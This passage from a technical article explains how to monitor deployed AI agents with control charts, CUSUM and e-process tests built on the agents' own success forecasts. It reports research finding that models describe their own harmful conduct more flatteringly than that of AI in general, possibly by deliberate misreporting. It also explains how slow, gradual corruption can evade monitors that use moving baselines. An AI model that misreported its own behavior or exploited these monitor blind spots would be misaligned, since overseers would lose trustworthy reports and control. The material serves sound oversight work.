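Operators may also want forecasts of an agent's behavior, such as the chance that it will break a rule or touch forbidden files, but the evidence on these is less encouraging than the evidence on forecasts of success. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether a model's description of its own conduct is specific to that model. Six of its twelve model entries were small or medium-sized models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without step-by-step reasoning.

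The nine evaluations covered conduct such as lying under pressure, breaking an airline's booking policy and exploiting a faulty scoring scheme, along with one test of knowledge. Each evaluation had several conditions. In one evaluation, a user insisted that the model's correct answer was wrong, and each academic subject was a separate condition. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each subject, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions track the differences between subjects perfectly, and 0 means they do not track them at all.

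A positive correlation alone would not show self-knowledge, because a model could produce one by describing how AI systems usually behave. The researchers therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also tested whether other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behavior, and whether Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, could make better use of a model's past record than the model itself.

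| Information provided | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models about themselves) |
| The model's past rates | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 (outside analyst) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models about themselves) |

In every row, the model's description of itself did worst, although the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. The average behavior of the other models, which required no questions, had a correlation of +0.53.

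The predictions were weak even after accounting for measurement noise. Each rate comes from a limited number of trials, so even perfect predictions would not correlate perfectly with it. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, called the *noise ceiling*, and left out cases where the behavior was too noisy or hardly varied. When models could see the exact questions, the typical self-prediction reached only 27% of its ceiling. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the uncertainty does not rule out a small improvement.

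The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned. They also could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

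A coding agent's stated 2% chance of editing a forbidden folder is therefore poor evidence about that particular agent. A monitor can still log the forecast, but almost all the information will come from the outcomes. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to the user 0% of the time in every subject. If an agent always forecasts 0%, its prediction error equals the outcome, so a chart of its errors is a count of incidents.

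Forecasts of task success depend less on self-knowledge. In the knowledge test, models predicted their own accuracy in each subject. Predictions made with access to the exact questions had a correlation of +0.43, the highest of the nine evaluations. Models largely find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to individual models. An agent can therefore usefully forecast its success from a general sense of which tasks are difficult.

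An agent's general sense of what AI systems can usually do may even help to reveal drift. If the agent bases its forecasts on that sense, they will not fall when its own performance does, so they will become too high. An agent with excellent self-knowledge would lower its forecasts as it got worse, and they would stay accurate. This is an inference from the results, since Blandfort and Pawar did not study agents that deteriorate.

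### Training agents to forecast better

Developers can also train an agent to make better forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024, on simulated household tasks. At every step, the agent stated its chance of completing the task. After the attempt ended, it received a reward for each forecast based on the Brier score. Four variants of this reward reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of the tasks.

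Much of that improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Its mean stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts tend to last longer. A program that always stated 5.7% would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, which is at best slightly better.

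Training also made the agent somewhat better at recognizing which tasks it was likely to fail. This raised its AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps, and from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 at the first step alone. Training did not detectably improve its ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, except in the first few steps of a text adventure game. Ranking tasks better is the more relevant gain for a monitor that collects one prediction before the work begins.

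Run length again accounts for part of the apparent skill. In separate tests on recorded attempts in three environments, training raised the AUROC of the agents' stated confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a simple rule that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79–0.86. When Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that these two quantities could explain, the trained agents still scored 0.63–0.81 and the untrained ones were near 0.5, so training had added some information beyond step number and output length.

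*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) reports a more extreme case. GPT-5.1 stated its confidence at each step of similar household tasks, and a formula based on the product of those numbers predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using only one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. An operator who combines forecasts from a whole run should check whether the result predicts success better than the run's length alone before concluding that the agent can estimate its chances of success.

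Improvements from tuning may also be narrow. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) tuned the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and instructions. GPT-5.5's calibration improved on command-line tasks from the same family as the tuning tasks, but showed no clear gain on independent tasks. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behavior, the models learned to predict some of that behavior. But the training also changed how the models acted, so their new predictions partly described their old behavior.

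### What subtracting the bias leaves behind

Subtracting an average bias *b* from every forecast lowers the Brier score by exactly *b*². Applying this correction to the published figures shows how much useful information remains once the bias is removed. The last column gives the score from always forecasting the true success rate.

| Forecasts | Brier score | After subtracting the bias | Constant forecast |
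|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, before the work | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, after the work | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before the work | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, after the work | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, before the work | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, after the work | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | 0.351 | 0.087 | 0.093 |

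Subtraction improves every score, but only two of the seven sets of forecasts end up better than the constant, and only by a little. Gemini's forecasts after the work are still far worse than the constant because they vary widely between tasks in ways almost unrelated to success. Platt scaling could shrink that variation but not rank the tasks better.

A monitor can still detect a fall in the success rate when an agent's forecasts have no discrimination, but it has more trouble telling whether the agent has become weaker or the work has become harder. The earlier coding agent succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 65% of hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from 40% to 80%, its overall success rate falls from 80% to 70%, although it is as capable as before. If it always forecasts 80%, its average error is now −0.10, the same as if a decline in ability had lowered its success rate to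 70%. If it instead forecasts 90% on routine tasks and 65% on hard ones, its average error is still zero.

This second agent needs to be only modestly good at predicting which tasks it will complete, since its forecasts have an AUROC of 0.69 on the original mix of tasks. With these forecasts, detecting a real decline of a given size would take only about 9% fewer tasks than with the constant forecast, because the variance of the errors is 0.145 instead of 0.16.

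## Building the error score and the control chart

A *control chart* is a running statistic with limits that an operator sets from a baseline period. When the statistic crosses a limit, the chart raises an alarm. To build one from prediction errors, the operator corrects the agent's forecasts, turns each error into a score and chooses a rule for combining the scores.

The chart's *average run length* is the mean number of tasks before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and its *detection delay* is the number of tasks between a real change and the alarm. Raising the limit lengthens both, so the delays of two charts can be compared fairly only if the charts have the same average run length.

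### The baseline period

A longer baseline period gives a more accurate estimate of the agent's normal error. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks, the rate measured over *n* tasks typically differs from the true rate by √(0.16/*n*). The table shows how this difference affects the CUSUM chart worked out below, which should run for 1,000 tasks between false alarms. The table assumes that the true success rate is lower than the rate measured during the baseline period.

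| Baseline tasks | Time at fifty tasks a week | Typical miss | Actual average run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 weeks | 4 points | about 260 tasks |
| 400 | 8 weeks | 2 points | about 470 tasks |
| 1,600 | 32 weeks | 1 point | about 670 tasks |

If the baseline period underestimates the true rate, the chart takes longer to detect a fall. With a true rate of 82% and a baseline estimate of 80%, false alarms come only about once every 2,600 tasks, but a ten-point fall takes about 115 tasks to detect instead of 87.

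For the coding agent, 400 tasks is a reasonable compromise, because a much longer baseline period may itself contain drift, as it would have for the interview agent that Zhang and Esposito studied. An operator can check for drift within the baseline by comparing its first and second halves, but with 200 tasks in each half, a difference of less than about eight points could be due to chance.

Resampling an agent's log can show whether it holds enough data for a baseline. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) did this check with surgical records in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. Their baseline was two years of heart surgery, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths. They drew 1,000 random samples from those operations with replacement, refitted their risk model to each sample and redrew the charts. Their conclusions about two sets of surgeons mostly held,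 although some of the redrawn charts for one experienced surgeon briefly crossed the limit.

The operator also uses the baseline period to fit a *recalibration curve*, of which Platt scaling is one kind. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, use a curve with two parameters. For a stated probability *x*, the corrected prediction is

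*g*(*x*) = δ*x*^γ / (δ*x*^γ + (1 − *x*)^γ).

The curve multiplies the log odds of each forecast by γ and adds ln δ. A δ below 1 lowers every forecast, and a γ below 1 moves forecasts toward 50% before that shift. If both equal 1, the forecasts stay the same. With δ = 0.62 and γ = 0.63, for example, a stated 95% becomes 80%, 85% becomes 65% and 50% becomes 38%. The operator chooses the δ and γ that make the baseline outcomes most probable, which is about as difficult as fitting a logistic regression.

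Franck and colleagues fitted the curve to a program that classified 10,000 images as vehicles or animals. They obtained δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17, and with these values the curve turns a stated 99% into about 66%. When they charted the uncorrected forecasts, the running total grew without bound. They fitted the curve to the same images they monitored, to guarantee that the chart started out calibrated. They note that a real monitor would probably need separate data. An operator could fit the curve to the first 250 baseline tasks and check it on the other 150.

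If the forecasts barely distinguish successes from failures, the fitted γ will be close to zero, and every task will get nearly the same corrected prediction.

The usual formulas for false alarms also assume that successive errors are independent. Xie argues that interactions with a deployed language model usually are not, since earlier answers and feedback shape later ones. A coding agent that has written a false note about a module may fail several tasks in a row. A simple check is the correlation between each error *e*ₜ and the next one:

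*r* = Σ(*e*ₜ − *ē*)(*e*ₜ₊₁ − *ē*) / Σ(*e*ₜ − *ē*)²,

where *ē* is the average error. With 400 independent tasks, *r* should fall between −0.1 and +0.1 about 95% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 that fades steadily over later tasks makes the variance of a long sum 1.5 times as large. The chart designed for 1,000 tasks between false alarms would then produce one roughly every 400.

Weiß (2017), in *Control Charts for Time-Dependent Categorical Processes*, describes two strategies for monitoring outcomes that depend on one another. One is to sample widely spaced segments of the process and allow for the dependence within each segment. For an agent, this could mean averaging the errors from each day's work. The other is to monitor continuously and allow for the dependence between successive points on the chart, which could mean raising the limit until simulations with the same correlation give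 the intended run length.

### What the predictions add to a count of successes

The forecasts help when the mix of tasks changes, because a chart of the success rate alone could show a drop even if the agent stayed the same. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 50% of hard ones. If it receives equal numbers of each, it succeeds on 70% overall. If the mix then shifts to 20% routine and 80% hard, the overall rate falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%.

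A CUSUM chart of successes, tuned to a fall from 70% to 60% and with an average run length of 1,000 tasks, would raise an alarm about 80 tasks after this shift toward harder tasks. If the agent forecasts 90% on routine tasks and 50% on hard ones, its average error remains zero, so a chart of its errors raises no alarm. The operator may still want to know that users now get working code only 58% of the time, but replacing the model would not help.

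Steiner and colleagues found both kinds of misleading alarm in the surgical records. Trainee surgeons' patients had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% for the whole center, and a plain chart signaled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing unusually well. The plain chart also signaled too many deaths for an experienced surgeon before the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared when the researchers allowed for each patient's risk before surgery, because the trainees had operated on easier cases and the experienced surgeon on harder ones.

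This advantage disappears if the agent forecasts 70% on every task, because the error chart then alarms exactly when the plain chart does.

Modest discrimination helps only a little. Suppose the agent correctly identifies whether a task is routine or hard three times in four. Its calibrated forecasts are then 80% for tasks it considers routine and 60% for the others. This gives an AUROC of 0.62, the value Kaddour and colleagues measured for forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made before it began work. When the mix changes, the average forecast falls only from 70% to 67%. The average error is −0.09, so the forecasts account for only a quarter of the 12-point drop in the success rate.

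The operator can make up for weak forecasts by recording each task's type in the log and estimating a separate baseline success rate for each type. This corrects only for differences that the log records. Steiner and colleagues based their risk estimates on a standard score computed from facts such as age and kidney function. They note that the score omits the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, partly because a surgeon could exaggerate it, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. An agent's own forecasts are just as open to this kind of exaggeration.

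### Shewhart, weighted-average and CUSUM charts

The oldest kind of control chart is the *Shewhart chart*, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. It judges each observation by itself and raises an alarm if the observation is too far from the baseline average μ:

alarm if *x*ₜ < μ − *k*σ or *x*ₜ > μ + *k*σ,

where σ is the baseline standard deviation and *k* sets the strictness. One failed task can never be surprising enough, so the operator has to group tasks. At fifty tasks a week and 80% success, forty should succeed. If the chart alarms at 34 or fewer, it gives a false alarm about once in 32 weeks, or 1,600 tasks. If success falls to 70%, each week has a 43% chance of an alarm, so detection takes 116 tasks on average. If it falls to 50%, the first full week almost always triggers the alarm.

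*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this chart maximizes the chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. It does worse on small, lasting changes because it ignores earlier observations.

The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, gives past errors some weight. In the form that JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026) gives, each new value is

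*z*ₜ = λ*e*ₜ + (1 − λ)*z*ₜ₋₁,

and the chart starts at its target, which for corrected prediction errors is zero. With λ = 0.02, an error loses half its weight after 34 tasks. While the agent succeeds 80% of the time and its corrected forecast is 80%, *z* varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.04. If success falls to 70%, *z* moves toward −0.10, which is 2.5 standard deviations away, and gets halfway there in 34 tasks. With λ = 0.2, it would move much faster, but its standard deviation would be 0.13 and the same fall would be hard to see. A small λ therefore suits small, lasting changes, and a large one suits big, sudden changes. According to the software company SAS, Roberts used simulations in 1959 to describe how this weight affects the average run length. The EWMA is also easy to read, because its value is an estimate of the agent's current bias.

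The *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence of a particular change. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The operator first specifies the change to look for, such as a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%. Each outcome then receives the score

*s*ₜ = ln(probability of the outcome after the change / probability before it),

and the chart adds the scores but never goes below zero:

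*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ).

The chart raises an alarm when the total *C*ₜ reaches the limit *h*. The scores average below zero before the change, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once they average above zero, the total climbs. Xie and colleagues show that *C*ₜ equals the evidence for a change at the past moment where that evidence is strongest. The last time the total was at zero is therefore an estimate of when the change began.

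The floor prevents a long good spell from hiding a later decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the CUSUM with a popular surgical chart that adds up expected minus observed deaths. That chart has no floor, so good results early on can offset later deaths. They simulated surgeons with a 10% death rate and inserted six deaths in a row just before the hundredth patient. At that patient, every CUSUM was above its limit, but only 32% of the charts without a floor were. They still recommend showing surgeons the simpler plot, with the CUSUM running in the background to generate the alarms. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, also describe a plot of observed minus expected outcomes as intuitive for surgeons without statistical training. An agent's operator could similarly put a running sum of prediction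 errors on the dashboard and use a CUSUM in the background for the alarms.

Page had studied the CUSUM's average run length, but proofs of how well it performs against other rules came later. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden was the first to treat change detection as a worst-case problem. The aim is to find the rule with the smallest average delay among all rules with at least a given average run length, assuming the least favorable moment for the change and the least favorable data before it. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Lorden proved that simple rules, including Page's, are optimal by this criterion in the limit as the average run length grows. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986), Moustakides proved that Page's rule is also optimal at finite run lengths.

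Those proofs assume independent observations and a known probability for each outcome before and after the change. An operator can only estimate the probabilities before the change and has to guess the ones after it. Some tests keep their error guarantees without a known baseline distribution. In practice, the best chart also depends on the size of the change. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* (2024) summarizes a comparison of four charts for yes-or-no clinical outcomes that found this and highlighted how quickly the CUSUM caught increases in adverse events.

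### The chart for a fall from 80% to 70%

Suppose an agent's corrected prediction is an 80% chance of success on every task, and a CUSUM is tuned to detect a fall in its success rate to 70%. Each failure adds ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.405 to the CUSUM, because failures are more likely after such a fall, and each success adds ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134. The following ten outcomes are invented.

| Task | Outcome | Score | Running total | Rounded version |
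|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | −0.134 | 0 (floor) | 0 |
| 2 | Failure | +0.405 | 0.405 | 3 |
| 3 | Success | −0.134 | 0.272 | 2 |
| 4 | Success | −0.134 | 0.138 | 1 |
| 5 | Success | −0.134 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 6 | Success | −0.134 | 0 (floor) | 0 |
| 7 | Failure | +0.405 | 0.405 | 3 |
| 8 | Failure | +0.405 | 0.811 | 6 |
| 9 | Success | −0.134 | 0.677 | 5 |
| 10 | Failure | +0.405 | 1.083 | 8 |

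Three failures in four tasks have raised the total to 1.083. If a change has occurred, the best estimate of its start is task 7, just after the total was last at zero. Whether a total of 1.083 triggers an alarm depends on the limit.

While the agent still succeeds 80% of the time, the score averages 0.2 × 0.405 − 0.8 × 0.134 = −0.0257 per task. After the fall, it averages 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.134 = +0.0282. Call the sizes of these averages *D*₀ and *D*₁. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give two approximations that ignore *overshoot*, the amount by which the total exceeds the limit when it crosses:

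average run length ≈ (*e*^*h* − *h* − 1) / *D*₀

detection delay ≈ (*e*^−*h* + *h* − 1) / *D*₁.

For an average run length of 1,000 tasks, *e*^*h* − *h* − 1 must equal 25.7, so the limit is about 3.41. The detection delay is then 2.44 / 0.0282, or about 87 tasks. At fifty tasks a week, the operator would get a false alarm about every twenty weeks and detect the fall in just under two weeks. An operator who runs many agents will want a longer average run length for each.

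Because of the logarithm in these formulas, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Doubling the average run length from 1,000 to 2,000 tasks raises the limit to about 4.04 and the delay from 87 to about 108 tasks. Lorden's formula for very long run lengths, which divides the logarithm of the run length by *D*₁, would give a delay of 245 tasks at a run length of 1,000. It is inaccurate here because 1,000 tasks is not long enough for so small a change.

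The last column of the table shows a version simple enough to keep by hand. It adds 3 for a failure, subtracts 1 for a success and raises an alarm at 24. Steiner and colleagues describe calculating run lengths by treating the total as moving between a limited number of levels, with a known chance of each move. For this rounded chart, their method gives an average run length of about 1,060 tasks and a delay of about 89, both including overshoot. The delay is close to what the approximations give for the same run length.

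The operator must decide in advance which change to look for. If the chart is tuned to detect a fall in the success rate to 50%, a failure scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 and a success scores ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.470. A limit of about 5.29 gives an average run length of 1,000 tasks, and the chart takes about 19 tasks to detect a fall to 50%. The table compares the two charts when the true success rate falls to different levels.

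| Chart tuned to a fall to | Limit | Delay if the rate falls to 75% | Delay if it falls to 70% | Delay if it falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.41 | about 200 tasks | about 87 | about 23 |
| 50% | 5.29 | about 280 tasks | about 110 | about 19 |

The chart tuned to the smaller fall is the safer choice here. It detects a drop to 50% only about four tasks later than the other chart, and it detects small declines much sooner. Steiner and Woodall saw a similar pattern in a simulation where the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% at the hundredth patient. By patient 200, a chart tuned to a doubling of the odds of death was above its limit in 12% of runs. Tuning it to the true change would have raised this only to 15%.

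Adding up the raw prediction errors is simpler but detects drift more slowly. The sum has a floor at zero, grows by 0.8 for each failure and falls by 0.2 for each success, so it has no tendency to rise or fall while nothing has changed. The alarm limit must therefore be set high, and a fall to 70% takes about 118 tasks to detect at the same average run length. Subtracting an allowance of 0.048 from each task's error fixes this, because the resulting scores, 0.752 and −0.248, are the CUSUM's scores on a different scale. The tolerance in Feng and colleagues' chart of overconfidence serves the same purpose.

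### Scores for tasks of different difficulty

When forecasts vary, a failure should count for more on a task that the agent expected to complete easily. Steiner and colleagues worked out how much more. Let *p* be the corrected probability of failure, and let *R* be the factor by which the change multiplies the odds of failure. The score is

ln[*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] for a failure and ln[1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] for a success.

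If the success rate falls from 80% to 70%, the odds of failure rise from 0.25 to 0.43, so *R* is 1.71. The size of the fall for a given *R* depends on the forecast.

| Corrected forecast of success | Score for a success | Score for a failure | Success rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.069 | +0.470 | 84% |
| 80% | −0.134 | +0.405 | 70% |
| 65% | −0.223 | +0.316 | 52% |
| 50% | −0.305 | +0.234 | 37% |

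This *risk-adjusted CUSUM* handles the earlier change in the mix of tasks well. With a limit of 3.41 and forecasts of 90% and 50%, its average run length is about 1,000 tasks when the mix is even and about 800 when 80% of tasks are hard.

For surgery, Steiner and colleagues chose *R* = 2, a doubling of the odds of death, and a limit of 4.5. This gave an average run length of about 9,600 patients between false alarms, or about nine years. When the odds doubled, the chart signaled after 215 patients on average. A chart that summed the raw differences between observed and expected deaths, set to the same average run length between false alarms, took 485.

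They also ran a second chart to detect improvement. If an agent improves and nobody updates the baseline, a later decline to the old level will go undetected. An alarm on the second chart means the operator should re-estimate the baseline.

The *calibration CUSUM* that Franck and colleagues proposed in October 2025 extends the risk-adjusted CUSUM. The operator specifies the change to look for using the recalibration curve's two parameters, δ and γ. Changing only δ gives Steiner's chart, while changing γ lets the operator look for forecasts that have become too extreme or too modest.

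An example is the earlier agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks whether it states 95% or 65%. The risk-adjusted chart in the table above would fall by an average of 0.02 per task and miss the problem. A calibration CUSUM tuned to γ = 0.5 would rise by 0.04 per task and eventually trigger an alarm.

Franck and colleagues also replace the fixed limit with one that adjusts to the forecasts. At each step, a program simulates thousands of outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated and computes the total the chart would reach for each. It sets the limit so that only a chosen fraction of these totals, such as 0.5%, lie above it. It then discards the totals above the limit and carries the rest into the next step. The chance of a false alarm at each step therefore stays about the same even if the mix of tasks changes.

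With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step, false alarms should come every 200 steps on average, and the researchers' simulated charts averaged one every 205 to 234 steps. When they doubled or halved either parameter and scored one outcome per step, the average delay before an alarm was between 28 and 43 steps. Individual waits vary widely around these averages. With a constant 0.5% chance per step, half of all false alarms come within 138 steps and a tenth within 21.

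A more realistic test used an image classifier trained without any pictures of airplanes or birds. The chart gave no alarm during 8,000 images of other vehicles and animals, then alarmed 47 images after airplanes and birds began to appear. This was an easy case because every image after that point was of a new kind. Detection would probably take longer if new kinds arrived only now and then. Detection also depended on the chart's parameters. Charts set up for forecasts that were too extreme or too low detected the change, but charts for forecasts that were too modest or too high did not. An operator who does not know what kind of change to expect can run several charts at once, but each adds false alarms.

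### Fixed and moving baselines

All the charts so far compare the agent with one baseline period. The monitor can instead use a moving baseline, which it keeps estimating from recent tasks. Franck and colleagues note that quality control practitioners usually fix the baseline from a target or preliminary data, while researchers who study drift in machine learning usually use the average of all observations to date.

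A moving baseline is useful when legitimate change is normal. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that exchanged answers to fifty questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. They used a Shewhart chart to track a summary of the agents' answers, not prediction errors. Limits fixed from rounds 100 to 300 caused repeated false alarms as the agents learned new answers. Limits based on the most recent 200 rounds adjusted to these changes and mostly avoided the false alarms.

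They then had one agent replace its answers with a meaningless fixed phrase from round 400 onward, at a rate that rose to 75%. When the rate rose over 10 rounds, the moving chart clearly detected the change. When it rose over 800 rounds, the chart's limits moved along with the change and it raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

The researchers prove that with a moving window, a sudden lasting change can raise the chance of an alarm only until all the data in the window comes from after the change. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness. It keeps the evidence accumulated while the change was entering the window, but a change slow enough to stay below the chart's allowance leaves none.

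Suppose the coding agent's success rate falls by half a percentage point a week, from 80% to 70% over twenty weeks. A baseline calculated from the last 200 tasks lags by about two weeks, so it stays within about one point of the current rate. The chart's allowance is almost five points, so the total keeps falling back to zero. With a baseline fixed at 80%, the total starts to climb once the success rate drops below about 75%, after roughly ten weeks.

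Surgical monitoring had the same problem early on. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998) adjusted each patient's estimated chance of survival for recent performance. Steiner and colleagues point out that this updating helps if the first estimate was poor, but can also let small, gradual changes go undetected.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary. They have not proved this, but it is plausible because an agent's slow improvement and its slow corruption can look the same in the data. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable. The operator can keep a fixed baseline and replace it only after a known event, such as a model update or a new testing tool, and only once a person has reviewed the agent's work. Keeping the old baselines lets the operator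 compare the agent with its state a year ago as well as last month. If the operator refitted the recalibration curve every week, the baseline would no longer be fixed.

The agent's forecasts can also act as a moving baseline. If the agent sees its past results and lowers its forecasts as its work gets worse, the error chart can miss the decline. An operator should therefore also chart the success rate against a fixed baseline. If only the success-rate chart raises an alarm, the tasks have become harder or the agent has become weaker, and its forecasts have fallen to match.

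## Tests that stay valid however often they are checked

Instead of a control chart, an operator could use an ordinary significance test of whether the agent still succeeds on 80% of its tasks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, on a number of tasks fixed in advance. Repeating the test raises that chance. For tests on separate batches of data, GLIDE's *Monitors*, a page of documentation for monitoring software, gives the chance of at least one false alarm after *t* tests at level α as 1 − (1 − α)^*t*. If the operator runs a 5% test on each week's tasks, the chance is 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year.

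Testing the whole record each time slows this inflation but does not stop it. If the coding agent does ten tasks a day and the operator repeats a two-sided 5% test on all the data every evening, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten days, 32% after fifty and 37% after a hundred. It approaches 100% as testing continues. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the problem with a standard confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. The limit met that rate when they checked it once, but when they kept rechecking it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

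The operator could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% among all future checks, for example in proportion to 1/*i*² for the *i*-th check. The hundredth check would then have a level of about three in a million. Such corrections waste data because they ignore the overlap between successive tests. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a limit based on betting was tighter than the corrected limits at every sample size they tried.

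### A bet against the forecasts

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against a claim. The operator can check this measure at any time without inflating the error rate. It behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the claim. In the running example, the claim is that the corrected predictions are right, so each task has an 80% chance of success. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and the total is multiplied by 0.875 after each success and by 1.5 after each failure.

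These factors are 0.7/0.8 and 0.3/0.2, so their logarithms are the scores of the CUSUM tuned to a fall from 80% to 70%. If the claim holds, the expected factor is

0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.

The game is then fair, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. If the success rate has fallen to 70%, the expected factor is 1.0625 and the money tends to grow.

Suppose ten of the first 20 tasks fail. The gambler then has 1.5¹⁰ × 0.875¹⁰, or about 15.2 units. A failure on task 21 raises this to about 22.8. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can reject the claim once the money reaches 20, so these 11 failures are enough. Even an agent with a 70% success rate would rarely fail this often. For such an agent, the money takes about 106 tasks on average to reach 20.

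The limit of 20 comes from *Ville's inequality*. Let *W*ₜ be the gambler's money after *t* tasks, in a game that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not favour the gambler. Then

P(*W*ₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 units. If this happened more than 5% of the time, the average final amount would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, and no stopping plan can achieve that in a fair game. Markov's inequality, an older result, gives the same bound for a single time chosen in advance, but Ville's inequality covers all times together.

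The operator may therefore check after every task or only after a user complains, and may extend a trial because the result is close, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) includes this freedom in its definition of an e-process, which is never negative and, while the claim holds, has an expected value of at most 1 under every rule for when to stop.

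The gambler must fix each bet before seeing the outcome, but the bet may depend on anything already known, including the forecast. For a task with a corrected forecast of 65%, the matching factors are 0.8 after a success and about 1.37 after a failure, and their expected value is again 1. The guarantee therefore holds even if the mix of easy and hard tasks changes, as long as the forecasts remain right for both.

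A forecast is right here only if it gives the correct probability in light of everything that happened before the task, not just on average. If a false note in the agent's memory makes its next few tasks likely to fail, a forecast of 80% success is wrong for those tasks. The test may then raise an alarm even if the agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks in the long run.

The guarantee also depends on the baseline. If the agent's true success rate was always 78%, the expected factor is 1.0125 per task, and after 100 tasks the gambler can expect about 3.5 units although the agent has not changed. The operator can allow for this by betting against the weaker claim that the success rate is at least 78%. The factors become 0.70/0.78, or about 0.90, for a success and 0.30/0.22, or about 1.36, for a failure. The game is then fair at 78% and unfavourable to the gambler at any higher rate. The test is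 also slower, because after a fall to 70% the money takes about 173 tasks to reach 20 units instead of 106.

### From one bet to a change detector

A single bet works well for checking whether the forecasts have been right since a particular date, such as a model update, but it is much worse at detecting a later change because the gambler loses money while the agent performs well. After 400 tasks at 80% success, the gambler typically has about 1/30,000 of a unit. If the success rate then falls to 70%, the gambler needs about 470 more tasks to reach 20 units.

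Shin and colleagues avoid this by starting a new bet, with a fresh unit, before every task. They combine the bets into an *e-detector*, either by adding up the money in all of them or by taking the largest amount. With *L*ₜ as the factor for task *t* (0.875 or 1.5 here) and a starting value of zero, each version needs only one line of arithmetic per task:

sum: *M*ₜ = *L*ₜ × (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1)

largest: *M*ₜ = *L*ₜ × max(*M*ₜ₋₁, 1).

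Statisticians call the sum the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, after two researchers who studied it in the 1960s. The logarithm of the largest bet is a CUSUM statistic.

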